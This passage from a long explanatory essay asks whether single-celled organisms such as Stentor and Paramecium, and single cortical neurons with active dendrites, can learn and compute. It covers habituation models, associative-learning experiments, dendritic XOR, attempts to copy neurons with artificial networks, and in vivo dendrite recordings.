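| 3 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

With leftover memory only, the second series repeats the first from its second tap onward, so a response of 0.67 is followed by 0.57 in both. With the second memory, a response of 0.67 is followed by 0.44 in the second series. The test is therefore to compare how fast the response falls from the same level in each series.

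The Harvard team made this comparison, and the two series differed in all 12 combinations. One of the journal's reviewers, who had suspected that potentiation in *Stentor* was just incomplete recovery, wrote that the data were clearly inconsistent with that idea. The details are somewhat uncertain because a single cell either contracts or doesn't, so the team had to estimate its probability of contracting by fitting a smooth curve. The team has also said it will make its claims about how potentiation fades more tentative.

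A single leaky integrator can't produce this difference, because x alone determines both the response and what the next tap will do to it. (Smart and colleagues say that one is enough for potentiation, but they only require lower responses in the second series, which leftover memory can provide.) One simple way to get the difference is to add a second memory, z, that fills from the first:

dx/dt = β(1 + z)u − αx

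dz/dt = γx − δz

If δ is much smaller than α, z drains much more slowly than x. After a rest, x may be nearly empty while z is still high, so the cell responds almost normally to the first tap but habituates quickly. The last column of the table corresponds to a z of 1.

The recovery data also suggest that the cells have more than one memory. After an hour's rest, cells tapped every minute had recovered to 70% of their original response, compared with 47% for those tapped every two minutes and 33% for every three. A single leaky integrator would produce the opposite pattern, because closely spaced taps leave it fuller. Smart and colleagues explain how two integrators in series, with the slower one second, can produce the observed pattern. Under rapid tapping, the first suppresses most of the signal, so little reaches the second. Under slow tapping, the first drains between taps and lets more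 through, and the second then takes a long time to empty. However, 60 taps take three hours at three-minute intervals and only one hour at one-minute intervals, so the length of the series might explain part of the difference.

### What the memory is made of

In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) gave the cells two drugs that block protein production. Such drugs tend to impair lasting memories in animals, but in *Stentor* they sped up habituation and made the memory last longer. This suggests that the cell needs new proteins to forget.

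The cell seems to remember by altering proteins it already has. Extra calcium in the water improved habituation, and drugs that interfere with adding phosphate groups to proteins or removing them impaired it. One of these drugs, KN-93, made the cells habituate more slowly and less completely. It blocks CaMKII, an enzyme that adds phosphates when calcium is present and that neurons also use in learning. But KN-93 also blocks some calcium channels, so it is unclear which effect impaired habituation.

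Rajan and colleagues favor a model in which a tap lets calcium into the cell, enzymes then tag the touch receptors on its surface, and the tagged receptors stop responding. This would help explain their oddest finding, that the memory can survive cell division. If the tagged receptors are spread over the whole surface, each daughter cell gets a share. UCSF, where Rajan did the work, stated more firmly in a news article that *Stentor* stores memories by modifying existing proteins. The experiments make that likely, but nobody has yet changed the tags on the receptors directly and shown that the memory changes with them. The physical basis of the second, slower memory is even less clear.

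### Can one cell connect two events?

Habituation involves one kind of stimulus, whereas in *associative learning* an organism connects two. Pavlov's dogs, for example, learned to salivate at a signal that came before food. Biologists have mostly assumed that associative learning requires a nervous system.

Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes a preprint from Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman's group that challenges the assumption that learning requires a brain. The group gave *Stentor* a weak tap, which few cells normally respond to, followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. After about ten pairs, the cells were contracting in response to the weak tap, but this response faded as the pairs continued.

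The fading could be ordinary habituation. The rise might be association, but it could also be *sensitization*, in which strong taps make a cell more responsive to any tap. To separate the two, an experimenter can give other cells the same number of weak and strong taps at unrelated times. If those cells also start contracting in response to weak taps, the pairing did not matter. Refractor doesn't mention such a control, and without one the rise and fall don't show whether the cells learned an association.

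In the 1950s, the psychologist Beatrice Gelber claimed to have found associative learning in another single-celled organism, *Paramecium*. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) re-examined her work in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*. Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire into a dish of paramecia, and on every third trial she coated it with the bacteria they eat. Afterwards, more of them clung to a clean wire than before. Paramecia exposed only to clean wires showed no such change.

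Donald Jensen, another psychologist, objected that bacteria had come off the wire and stayed nearby, so the paramecia were gathering around food. Gelber replied that she stirred the dish between trials and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria. In 1958 Katz and Deterline repeated Gelber's experiment and got the same effect, but it disappeared when they stirred vigorously after the last training trial.

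Gershman and colleagues think that stirring may have undone the learning. It spread bacteria through the dish, so the wire no longer signalled food. Animals also stop responding to a signal if food is just as common without it. This explanation is possible, but animals usually need repeated experience to learn that a signal has become useless, and the paramecia were stirred only once. An older reply was that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze if someone shook the rat first.

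Two of Gelber's other results are harder to explain by leftover food. The paramecia did not approach the wire in the dark, although they should be able to follow a chemical trail without light. And *Where is Memory Information Stored in the Brain?* (2021) describes an experiment in which Gelber put the food at the edge of the dish and a clean wire in the middle. Half an hour later, these paramecia gathered around a new, sterile wire more than paramecia that had received food without a wire. Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning. It might be fairer to call the demonstration plausible until somebody repeats the experiments with modern tracking and a chemical check for bacteria.

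Better-controlled evidence comes from 1979, when Hennessey and colleagues taught paramecia to avoid a vibration by pairing it with an electric shock. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* states that this experiment did not rule out sensitization. But Gershman and colleagues report that it included the relevant control, and that paramecia given vibrations and shocks at unrelated times did not learn. If they are right, this is probably the strongest case for associative learning in a single cell.

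### Gallistel's argument for memory inside neurons

Single cells have no synapses, so if they can learn, they must store memories some other way. Randy Gallistel, a psychologist and co-author of the 2021 reassessment, thinks brains also store memories without using synapses.

Gallistel regards learning as taking information from experience and storing it where later computations can use it. For example, if an animal hears a tone and feels a puff of air on its eye a fixed time later, it learns to blink at the right moment, so it must have stored the length of the wait. Gallistel thinks this requires a memory like a computer's, in which the brain can write a value and later read it back.

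The usual theory is that learning changes the strengths of synapses. Gallistel argues that these strengths don't hold the information in a readable form. For example, a few pairings with a short wait and many pairings with a long one might leave a synapse equally strong, in which case nothing could recover the wait from its strength. He also argues that synapses are unstable because their molecules keep being replaced, and that computing with spikes uses roughly ten trillion times as much energy as computing with molecules inside a cell.

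A molecule such as RNA could easily hold a number. Each position has four possible letters, so ten letters have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. But nobody knows how a neuron would write a duration into such a molecule or read it out.

Those who think synapses store memories can answer that a brain could store a duration across many synapses. If some neurons fire soon after the tone and others fire later, strengthening the synapses of those active just before the puff would record the time between the two. Defenders of this view can also accept that chemical changes inside neurons matter for memory. On the most established view, changes to DNA's chemical tags and packaging help a neuron make the proteins it needs to alter its synapses. Blocking some of these changes should then impair memory even if synapses store it.

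Some experiments support the idea that memories are stored inside cells. Gershman and colleagues cite evidence that individual Purkinje cells, a type of neuron in the cerebellum, can themselves encode the wait between tone and puff. They also cite a 2018 study in which RNA from trained sea slugs made untrained ones more sensitive to touch, although it didn't show that the memory had been stored in the RNA. Researchers also claimed to transfer memories between animals in the 1960s, but careful attempts to repeat that work failed.

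*Stentor* gives Gallistel's argument only limited support. It shows that a cell can remember for hours without synapses. But as far as anyone knows, its memory is a running total that rises with each tap and falls over time. A cell with this kind of memory can't recall whether the third tap came after one minute or two, and no other process is known to look up the stored information. Gallistel's argument requires a memory that can hold separate values until another process needs them, as a Turing machine's tape can.

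### Do these cells compute?

*Stentor* can react differently to two identical taps, depending on the taps before them, whereas a mechanical thermostat reacts only to the current temperature. *E. coli* also has a memory, but *Stentor*'s lasts far longer, and past experience changes how fast *Stentor* learns as well as how it responds.

Under the causal definition, *Stentor* computes a contraction probability from its history of taps, at least for the intervals experimenters have tried. Whether it does so with two leaky memories in a chain is less certain, because the evidence for the chain comes from behavior. To test this directly, the Harvard team proposes restoring a habituated cell's response partway through a series of taps and seeing whether the cell still learns unusually fast. In *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism*, Wallace Marshall, who leads the UCSF work, describes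 plans to test a similar model with new sequences of strong and weak taps.

The mechanistic definition also requires a function and medium-independence. The function is fairly clear, because a cell that ignores harmless jolts can keep feeding. It is less clear that the process is medium-independent. Smart and colleagues note that a simple circuit with a diode also habituates, but this shows only that the same equations can describe different materials. A better test would be to produce the electrical effect of a tap without touching the cell and see whether the cell habituates in the same way.

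For the representational definition, the dispute about association matters most. *Stentor*'s memory can be called a record of recent taps, but a critic can say that its receptors have merely become less sensitive. A paramecium that approaches a clean wire because wires used to come with food is a better candidate for having a representation, since it seems to be wrong about the wire.

None of these cells meets the digital definition. *Stentor* either contracts or doesn't, and each cell tends to habituate fairly suddenly, but an output with two possible values is not a string of symbols. These cells aren't known to be universal computers either, because no one knows how to give them a program or a memory they could use as a tape.

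## What one neuron can compute

Most artificial neural networks and many models of the brain consist of *point neurons*, which respond to a weighted sum of their inputs, much like the McCulloch-Pitts unit in the first section. A point neuron has no shape, so where an input arrives on the cell makes no difference. In Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons*, the neuroscientist Bartlett Mel describes this as the neuron "being collapsed into a point in space".

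A real neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs, spread over a tree of dendrites. The main excitatory type is the pyramidal neuron. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) explains that its short basal dendrites, around the cell body, mainly receive signals from the senses, while its long apical dendrite mainly receives feedback from other parts of the brain. Dendrites change these signals as they combine them, which a point neuron leaves out. A point neuron would be a fair summary if dendrites only collected the signals and passed them on, since smaller weights could account for inputs that arrive farther from the cell body.

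### How a dendrite adds up signals

The simplest effect is *passive spread*. Charge that enters a dendrite at a synapse flows along the branch, and some of it leaks out through the membrane. In a long, uniform branch, a steady voltage falls by the same fraction over each equal distance. If it halves twice on the way to the cell body, a change of 10 millivolts at the tip is only 2.5 millivolts there.

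Signals also take time to travel, so their order matters. Suppose signals from three synapses need 2, 4 and 6 milliseconds to reach the cell body, and the synapses become active 2 milliseconds apart. If the farthest synapse is active first, all three signals arrive at 6 milliseconds and add up. If the nearest is first, they arrive at 2, 6 and 10 milliseconds, and the peak is lower. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) traces the mathematics of such cables to Wilfrid Rall, who began publishing it in 1959.

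Because of *saturation*, two inputs on the same branch have less than twice the effect of one. An excitatory synapse opens channels that pull the voltage toward about 0 millivolts, and the closer the voltage is to that level, the less effect another open channel has. Suppose a branch rests at −70 millivolts and each active synapse has the same conductance as the branch's resting leak. One synapse then brings the voltage halfway to 0, a rise of 35 millivolts. Two synapses bring it two-thirds of the way, a rise of about 47 millivolts instead of 70.

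The *NMDA receptor*, a channel at many excitatory synapses, can have the opposite effect. It needs the chemical signal glutamate to open, but at resting voltage a magnesium ion still blocks its pore. The ion leaves only when the voltage rises, so the receptor conducts well only if neighbouring synapses are active too. (Other receptors at the same synapses, called AMPA receptors, open at any voltage and provide the first push.) In their simulations, Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use a standard formula for the share of its full conductance that the receptor reaches at a voltage of V millivolts:

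share = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.077V) / 3.57)

This gives about 2% at −70 millivolts, 14% at −40 and 43% at −20. The current through the open receptors raises the voltage further, which unblocks more receptors. If enough neighbours are active, this feedback produces an *NMDA spike*. According to Hu and colleagues, an NMDA spike lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and spreads only about 30 micrometres along the branch. Dendrites can also produce spikes carried by calcium, which in the apical dendrite spread much farther and can make the cell body fire a burst.

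### Two branches make a two-layer network

These local effects allow a neuron to respond differently to the same number of inputs depending on where they arrive. Suppose first that a neuron has inputs A and B on one branch and C and D on another, that the branches saturate as above, and that the cell body fires when the total reaches 60 millivolts. Two inputs on the same branch raise it by 47 millivolts, while one input on each branch raises each by 35, for a total of 70.

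Suppose instead that a single input on a branch contributes 10 millivolts, two inputs on the same branch trigger a local spike that contributes 40, and the cell body fires at 30.

| Active inputs | Branches that saturate | Branches with local spikes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (same branch) | 47, silent | 40, fires |
| C and D (same branch) | 47, silent | 40, fires |
| A and C (different branches) | 70, fires | 20, silent |
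| B and D (different branches) | 70, fires | 20, silent |

No point neuron can match either column. Each input appears exactly once in the first two pairs and exactly once in the last two, so the weights add up to the same total in both groups. A point neuron therefore can't reach its threshold for both pairs in one group and miss it for both pairs in the other.

The neuron in the last column is a two-layer network. Its branches act as AND units, and its cell body acts as an OR unit that receives their outputs. According to Quanta Magazine, Mel and Yiota Poirazi came to see pyramidal neurons this way after Mel and others found that dendrites produce local spikes and have their own thresholds. The middle column shows that a neuron can do more than a point neuron even if its dendrites never spike. Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin showed this in *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute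 Linearly Non-separable Functions* (2013) by listing the functions that simple model neurons can produce. Their result matters for cells such as some interneurons, whose dendrites may be entirely passive.

Neither kind of branch can compute XOR, because in both columns adding an input can never stop the cell from firing. Inhibition can solve this. Suppose input X excites the first branch and inhibits the second, while Y does the reverse. Each input changes a branch's voltage by 10 millivolts, and a branch spikes at 5. X alone brings the first branch to 10 and the second to −10, so the first spikes. Y alone makes the second spike. When both inputs are active, their effects cancel on each branch and neither spikes. However, a neuron generally either excites its targets or inhibits them, so X and Y would each need a helper neuron to deliver the inhibition, and the computation would take three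 cells.

It is unclear how many separate units a real dendritic tree contains. In the models that Shapira and colleagues review, a human pyramidal neuron could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat's. Hu and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether the natural unit is a whole region of the tree, a branch, or even a single spine, the tiny bump that holds a synapse.

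### A dendrite that responds less to more

A spike that shrinks as its input gets stronger could produce XOR on a single branch, without inhibition. A team in Berlin and Crete found such spikes in slices of human cortex (Gidon 2020, *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*). They injected current into the dendrites of pyramidal neurons from layers 2 and 3, near the surface of the cortex, and recorded brief spikes carried by calcium. An ordinary spike is about the same size however strong the current that triggers it. These spikes were largest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them, and they shrank as it increased.

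The tissue recordings show the shrinking spikes but not XOR. XOR appeared in a computer model that Poirazi and Athanasia Papoutsi built to reproduce the neurons' behavior. The model dendrite spiked when either of two inputs was active but not when both were.

Li and colleagues use the same description of the spikes. In their version, the strength of the spike current is multiplied by

K = e^(−(V + 36) / 11.7),

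where V is the dendrite's voltage in millivolts when the spike begins and −36 is the threshold. Suppose that either input alone brings the dendrite from its resting level of −75 to −35, and that both together bring it to −15. K is then 0.92 for one input and 0.17 for two, so the second input cuts the current by more than four-fifths. The proof in the first section that no threshold unit can produce XOR therefore doesn't apply to this dendrite.

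Li and colleagues tested whether the effect holds under the irregular input that neurons receive in a brain. They simulated three human neurons of different shapes and gave each synapse its own random train of signals. One group of synapses formed pathway X and another pathway Y. Either pathway alone made the neuron fire. With both active, the dendrite stayed at a high voltage instead of dropping back between spikes, a state called *depolarization block*. Calcium spikes that began at this voltage were weak, and the high voltage also spread to the cell body and stopped it from firing. The researchers repeated three of the set-ups 20 times at each of two input rates, with new random signals each time, and the full XOR pattern appeared in 18 to 20 of every 20 runs.

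The pattern appeared whether the synapses were close together or scattered over several branches, and on both apical and basal dendrites. But it disappeared when all the synapses in a pathway became active at the same instant, because the voltage jumped and then fell back before a lasting block could form. The strength of the input also has to be within a certain range. In one set-up, a neuron with 140 active synapses kept firing when each synapse received 10 signals a second, but went silent at 40 a second. A pathway of that size at the higher rate would silence the neuron by itself.

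Li and colleagues call this mechanism universal, which is a strong claim to base on three cell shapes with the same electrical settings and no inhibitory synapses. They acknowledge that the explanation based on block comes from their model and still needs testing in real neurons. They also describe 40 signals a second as strong, sustained input, not typical background activity. As with the *lac* genes, the name of a logic gate summarises a smoother curve, which here rises and then falls.

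Poirazi questioned why a neuron would need more complicated units inside it when two dendrites together can already produce XOR. Matthew Larkum, who led the Berlin group, said researchers don't yet know how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active (remarks reprinted by ECN Berlin).

### Measuring a neuron by how hard it is to copy

XOR has only two inputs and a pyramidal neuron has thousands, so a broader approach is to ask how large an artificial network must be to copy everything the neuron does. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, used a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed it random inputs, then trained artificial networks to predict from those inputs whether the simulated neuron would fire in each millisecond.

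They scored each network by the chance that it assigns a higher spike probability to a millisecond with a spike than to one without. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Simulated neuron | Network that copied it well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Point neuron with a leak | 1 unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 neuron without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Complete layer 5 neuron | 7 layers of 128 units | 0.991 |

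The NMDA receptors therefore account for most of the difficulty. A network needed only four units to copy a single branch with nine NMDA synapses. One of those units responded best when the inputs arrived in order from the tip of the branch toward the cell body.

ELSC's *Paper of the Month September 2021* (2021) reports that the complete neuron needed five to eight layers in the version published in *Neuron* in 2021. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) also covered the work, and its estimate of about 1,000 artificial neurons for one biological neuron drew a lot of attention.

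Beniaguev and colleagues point out that this ratio is only an upper limit, since a smaller network that their training missed might do equally well. They also explain that only the network's first layer corresponds to synapses that the neuron can change. The other layers describe fixed properties of the cell, so one neuron is not equivalent to a thousand units that can all learn.

Commenters on a forum thread, *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* (St Jules, 2021), raised further objections. One of them, Irving, noted that nobody had tried the reverse, copying an artificial network with simulated biological neurons. That might also take many neurons, because two kinds of machine can be bad at imitating each other. He added that the ratio of artificial to biological neurons might shrink when a network copies many neurons at once. Another commenter compared the neuron to a transistor,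 which takes 22 parameters to model even roughly, although a chip uses it as an on-off switch. Much of a neuron's complexity could be similarly irrelevant to its function.

These are good reasons not to multiply the number of neurons in a brain by 1,000. They matter less for the comparison between a neuron with NMDA receptors and the same neuron without them, because the researchers measured both the same way.

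### Human and rat neurons

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, the preprint of a paper that appeared in PNAS in 2026, turned this approach into an index. They kept the network at three layers and measured how badly it copied each neuron:

index = ½ log₁₀(1000 × (1 − score))

A neuron gets 0 if the network's score is 0.999 and 1 if the score is 0.9. Twelve simulated human neurons averaged 0.38, which corresponds to a score of about 0.994, and twelve simulated rat neurons averaged 0.22, which corresponds to about 0.997. The network copied both kinds well, but fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much for the human neurons.

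Part of the difference came from shape. When the researchers gave every cell rat synapses, human cells still had a higher average index, although the gap was smaller. The best single predictor of a cell's index was the total surface area of its dendrites. The rest of the difference came from the synapses. In the models, human synapses are stronger than rat ones, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Giving a cell both features raised its index a lot, but either one alone raised it only slightly.

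Recordings from real tissue raise a problem for this part of the explanation. *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation* (Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues, 2022) found that human pyramidal neurons produce fewer NMDA spikes than rodent ones, and its models suggested that this is because human dendrites are wider. Aizenbud and colleagues cite this result as a contrary finding. However, Aizenbud's models leave out active calcium channels in the dendrites, so they can't produce the spikes that Gidon's team recorded. Including those channels might make the human cells harder to copy.

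A university press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, presents the study as a possible explanation of human cognitive abilities. It says human neurons are more complex than those of "other mammals", but the preprint compares them only with rat neurons. Even if the difference is real, a neuron that is harder to copy doesn't necessarily do anything more intelligent.

### Training one neuron

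Another commenter in St Jules's thread pointed out that a falling leaf is also hard to simulate. But nobody can adapt a leaf to perform different useful computations. To show that a neuron is different, someone has to change its synapses and get it to do a chosen task. The June 2026 preprint *What can a neuron compute* does this with a detailed model of a rat layer 5 neuron.

The method, called TwinProp, uses an artificial network that copies the neuron with millisecond accuracy. When the neuron's output is wrong, the algorithm traces the error backward through this "twin" to find which changes would reduce it. It can then adjust how strong the detailed neuron's synapses are and where they sit on the dendrites.

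After training, the model neuron could classify natural images and sounds with high accuracy. It did much better than a perceptron, which is a threshold unit with trainable weights, and better than a point neuron with a leak. If the accuracy came mostly from the step that turns each image into input spikes, a perceptron that received the same spikes should have done about as well.

The neuron also learned XOR and 10-bit parity, the task of determining whether the number of 1s among ten binary inputs is odd. Changing any one input always reverses the correct answer. A single threshold unit can get at most 638 of the 1,024 possible patterns right, or about 62%, for example by firing whenever five or more inputs are 1.

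The preprint includes a version of the third check, intervention. The model neuron did much worse when the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors and other voltage-dependent mechanisms, or when they collapsed the dendritic tree so that inputs no longer had separate branches. It also used these mechanisms across more of the tree on harder tasks. This is good evidence that the model's dendrites contribute to the result by doing more than adding up inputs.

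### Does "can be trained to" mean "does"?

The fact that a neuron can perform a computation doesn't mean that it does so in a living brain. TwinProp had advantages that a living neuron is unlikely to have. It was given the correct answers, it could calculate with a copy of the whole cell, and it could move synapses to better places. As far as anyone knows, a synapse can change only in response to the voltages and chemicals that reach it.

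The learning rule can greatly affect what a neuron achieves. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* describes training a detailed model of a layer 5 neuron with the perceptron learning rule. The model had active dendrites, but it performed only about as well as an ordinary perceptron.

Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, used cable theory to derive a learning rule that takes the dendrites into account. By changing only the strengths of their synapses, single neurons in the simulations learned computations that would normally require a network. So a neuron may not need anything as powerful as TwinProp to use its dendrites well. The simulations aren't evidence that living neurons follow this rule, though. That evidence would have to come from recordings in living animals, such as those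 in the July 2026 study that Scientific American calls the first direct evidence in animals that dendrites compute independently of the cell body.

### A verdict on capacity

Under the causal definition, a pyramidal neuron can very probably compute functions that no point neuron can. The evidence is strongest for branches with their own thresholds, because experimenters have recorded local spikes in dendrites and the rest follows by simple arithmetic. It is weaker for XOR in a single dendrite, because researchers have recorded the shrinking spikes but have combined two inputs only in models. It is weakest for 10-bit parity, which so far has been shown only in simulation.

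What a neuron can be trained to do can't settle whether it computes under the representational or mechanistic definitions. In the training experiments, the researchers decided what the inputs stood for and what the neuron's function was, so the results don't show that its activity represents anything in an animal or that computing parity is ever its function.

None of this evidence shows that a neuron meets the digital definition. Li and colleagues say they don't mean the neuron acts as an abstract digital logic gate, since its inputs and voltages remain graded. *What can a neuron compute* calls pyramidal neurons "general-purpose" analog units, meaning that different synapses suit them to different tasks, not that they are universal computers. A neuron trained on ten binary inputs has no obvious way to handle an eleventh without further training, whereas the two-state automaton from the first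 section can find the parity of a string of any length.

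## Whether neurons in living brains use that capacity

In detailed models, a single pyramidal neuron looks like a small network. But in recordings from living brains, a simple weighted sum often predicts very well when a neuron will be active. The physicist Christopher Lynn reported an example in 2025, which *Nature Physics* published in 2026 as *Simple input–output dependencies explain neuronal activity*. According to Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026), the findings fit the model neuron that McCulloch and Pitts proposed in 1943.

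### How much a weighted sum can predict

Lynn took recordings of many neurons at once, cut them into short time windows, and marked each neuron as active or silent in each window. He then treated one neuron as the output and some of the others as its inputs. Ten inputs can be active or silent in 1,024 combinations, so a full description of the output neuron would need 1,024 probabilities. Lynn's model needs only 11 numbers. It has to match how often the output neuron is active, and how often it is active together with each input. Of all the models that match those frequencies, Lynn used the one that assumes least about everything else. Statisticians call it a logistic model:

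P(active) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is 1 if that input is active and 0 if it is silent. The model is a point neuron with a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. If b is −3 and two inputs each have a weight of 2, the neuron is active 5% of the time when both inputs are silent, 27% when one is active and 73% when both are. No term in the formula depends on a particular combination of inputs, so the model can't produce XOR.

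Lynn chose the inputs by how well they predict the output, adding one neuron at a time and always picking the one that most reduced the remaining uncertainty. That uncertainty is the *entropy*, measured in bits. A neuron that is active in 10% of windows has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so a model that leaves 0.047 bits explains 90% of its variability. The model would explain all the variability of a neuron that computes OR, but none for a neuron that computes XOR on two independent inputs, each active half the time, because the output is then active half the time whatever either input does alone.

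The model explained more than 90% of the variability in a recording of 1,485 neurons in the mouse hippocampus and 91% in the mouse visual cortex. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, it explained 62% with a median of five inputs per neuron. The unexplained variability could come from combinations of inputs, influences outside the recording or chance, so combinations of the chosen inputs can account for less than a tenth of the variability in the mouse recordings. Scientific Frontline reports that Lynn had expected direct effects, combinations and outside influences to have roughly equal shares.

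*How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) describes the weights in this model as functional dependencies among the recorded cells. They are not the strengths of synapses. Suppose two neurons in the hippocampus both fire when a mouse reaches the same corner. Each neuron's activity predicts the other's, so the model gives them a large weight even if no synapse connects them. The model also compares activity within the same time window, so it can't show which neuron influenced which. A recording of 1,485 cells will also miss most of the thousands of inputs that a typical pyramidal neuron receives.

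### Dendrites that differ from the cell body

Attila Losonczy's laboratory recorded from the dendrites and cell bodies of individual neurons while mice ran through a virtual world for water. The team used voltage imaging, in which a fluorescent sensor in the cell's membrane changes brightness with the voltage. The neurons were in CA3, a part of the hippocampus that contains many *place cells*, which fire when the animal is in a particular place.

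In familiar surroundings, the dendrites mostly matched the cell body. When the researchers moved the reward, the cell bodies soon adjusted, but some dendrites kept their earlier pattern (UT Southwestern, *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests*, 2026). *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) reports that in an entirely new virtual world, by contrast, the dendrites farthest from the cell body changed first, and the cell body and nearby dendrites later adopted the same pattern.

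*Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (2026) concludes in its abstract that the dendritic tree contains "multiple independent computational units". The recordings are good evidence of independent activity, but it is less clear that they show independent computation, because a branch that merely passes signals along will also change its activity when its inputs change. In Mesa's article, the neuroscientist Gabrielle Girardeau says that CA3 neurons are so densely connected to one another that a dendrite's apparent independence could come from the surrounding network. The far dendrites and the cell body might both be responding to a change elsewhere, at different speeds.

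Other recordings suggest that this independence is limited. Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, also studied CA3 in navigating mice, but measured calcium instead of voltage. Dendrites were generally active at the same time as the cell body, although the match weakened with distance from it, and some spikes probably started in the dendrites.

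In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) found still less independence in neurons of cortical layers 2 and 3. They recorded several apical branches of the same cell at once. For branches more than 300 micrometres apart, the correlation between voltages averaged 0.73 under anaesthesia and 0.50 in awake mice. Measurement noise would have limited the correlation between even identical voltages to about 0.94 and 0.85 respectively, so the branches shared much of their activity but not all of it. Brief local events, probably dendritic spikes, occurred about three times a minute in awake mice, and none triggered a spike at the cell body.

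The method could detect local signals, since shining light on one branch of a cell with light-sensitive channels usually produced a response mainly in that branch. Dendrites can therefore separate signals to some degree, but in these mice they rarely seemed to do so. However, the mice were anaesthetised or resting quietly, and in Losonczy's experiments the activity of dendrites differed most from that of the cell body when the mice had something new to learn.

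The best evidence that a cell body uses activity in its dendrites comes from an intervention by Ninglong Xu's team in Shanghai, described by 江 and 郑 (2026) in *新研究证实树突计算为认知灵活性在细胞层面信息处理基础*. Mice had to classify sounds as high or low, but the boundary moved without warning, so they had to infer the current rule from their rewards. In layer 5 neurons of the auditory cortex, the apical dendrites mainly reflected the inferred rule, while the cell bodies mostly reflected the sound. Both carried signals related to the mouse's choice. When the researchers used light to suppress activity in the dendrites, the choice signal at the cell body became much weaker.

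This experiment meets the third and fifth of the five checks better than the CA3 recordings do. The researchers changed one part of the cell and saw the expected change in another part, so that second part evidently uses what the dendrites supply. The experiment doesn't show that the cell combines rule and sound in a way no weighted sum could, because removing one input to a weighted sum would also weaken the result.

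### Most isolated signals fade on the way

In *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo*, Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a signal at a spine, the bump that holds a synapse, reaches the cell body. They studied neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, in anaesthetised mice. They imaged the voltage of spines and basal dendrites while recording from the cell body with an electrode.

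When the cell body was at rest, 80.1% of the events at spines produced little or no detectable signal in it. The average voltage change was about 23 millivolts at the spine, 15 in the neighbouring dendrite and only 0.6 at the cell body. Signals that arrived together had a larger effect on the cell body, which the researchers could measure whether the inputs came from spontaneous activity, a puff of air on the whiskers or direct stimulation.

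A weighted sum with a threshold also ignores isolated inputs, so this result isn't evidence against it. If each input adds 0.6 millivolts and the neuron needs a rise of 15 millivolts to fire, 25 inputs have to arrive together. It would count against a point neuron if inputs close together on one branch had more effect than equally strong inputs spread over several. Cornejo and colleagues think that their neurons favor "coincident or clustered" activity, but only a preference for clustered activity would be evidence against a point neuron.

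Simple leakage doesn't seem to explain the loss fully. A standard passive model predicted about 2.7 millivolts at the cell body, not the observed 0.6, and the loss didn't depend on the spine's distance from the cell body. The constant signals in a living brain may change how dendrites carry each one. The exact numbers are uncertain because the sensor can't reliably detect the smallest events and the researchers had to average many signals.

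Neurons also show combination effects in their responses to natural sounds. In *Flexible integration of natural stimuli by auditory cortical neurons*, Ang, Clopath and Kozlov (2026) played pairs of mouse calls to anaesthetised mice. For many pairs, a neuron responded no more to both calls together than to the call that drove it more strongly alone, which resembles OR. For others, it responded more than the sum of its responses to each call alone, or fired only when both were played, which resembles AND. The same neuron could show OR-like responses to some pairs and AND-like responses to others.

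A single threshold unit can do this too. With a threshold of 2, two inputs of weight 2 give OR, while two other inputs of weight 1 give AND. The recordings fit this pattern: responses were more like OR when each call activated the neuron strongly and more like AND when the calls were weak. Sound signals also pass through many other cells before they reach the cortex, so some of the combining may happen earlier. The results show that neurons don't simply add their responses to two sounds, but not that dendrites are responsible.

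### Why a simple description can hide a complicated mechanism

Dehghani argues that a neuron's apparent complexity depends on how finely someone observes it. Similarly, a coastline measures longer with a shorter ruler, because the shorter ruler follows more of the bays. *Coarse-graining*, which means describing a system by fewer, cruder variables, can turn a complicated relation into a simple one, but it can't add information about what the neuron will do.

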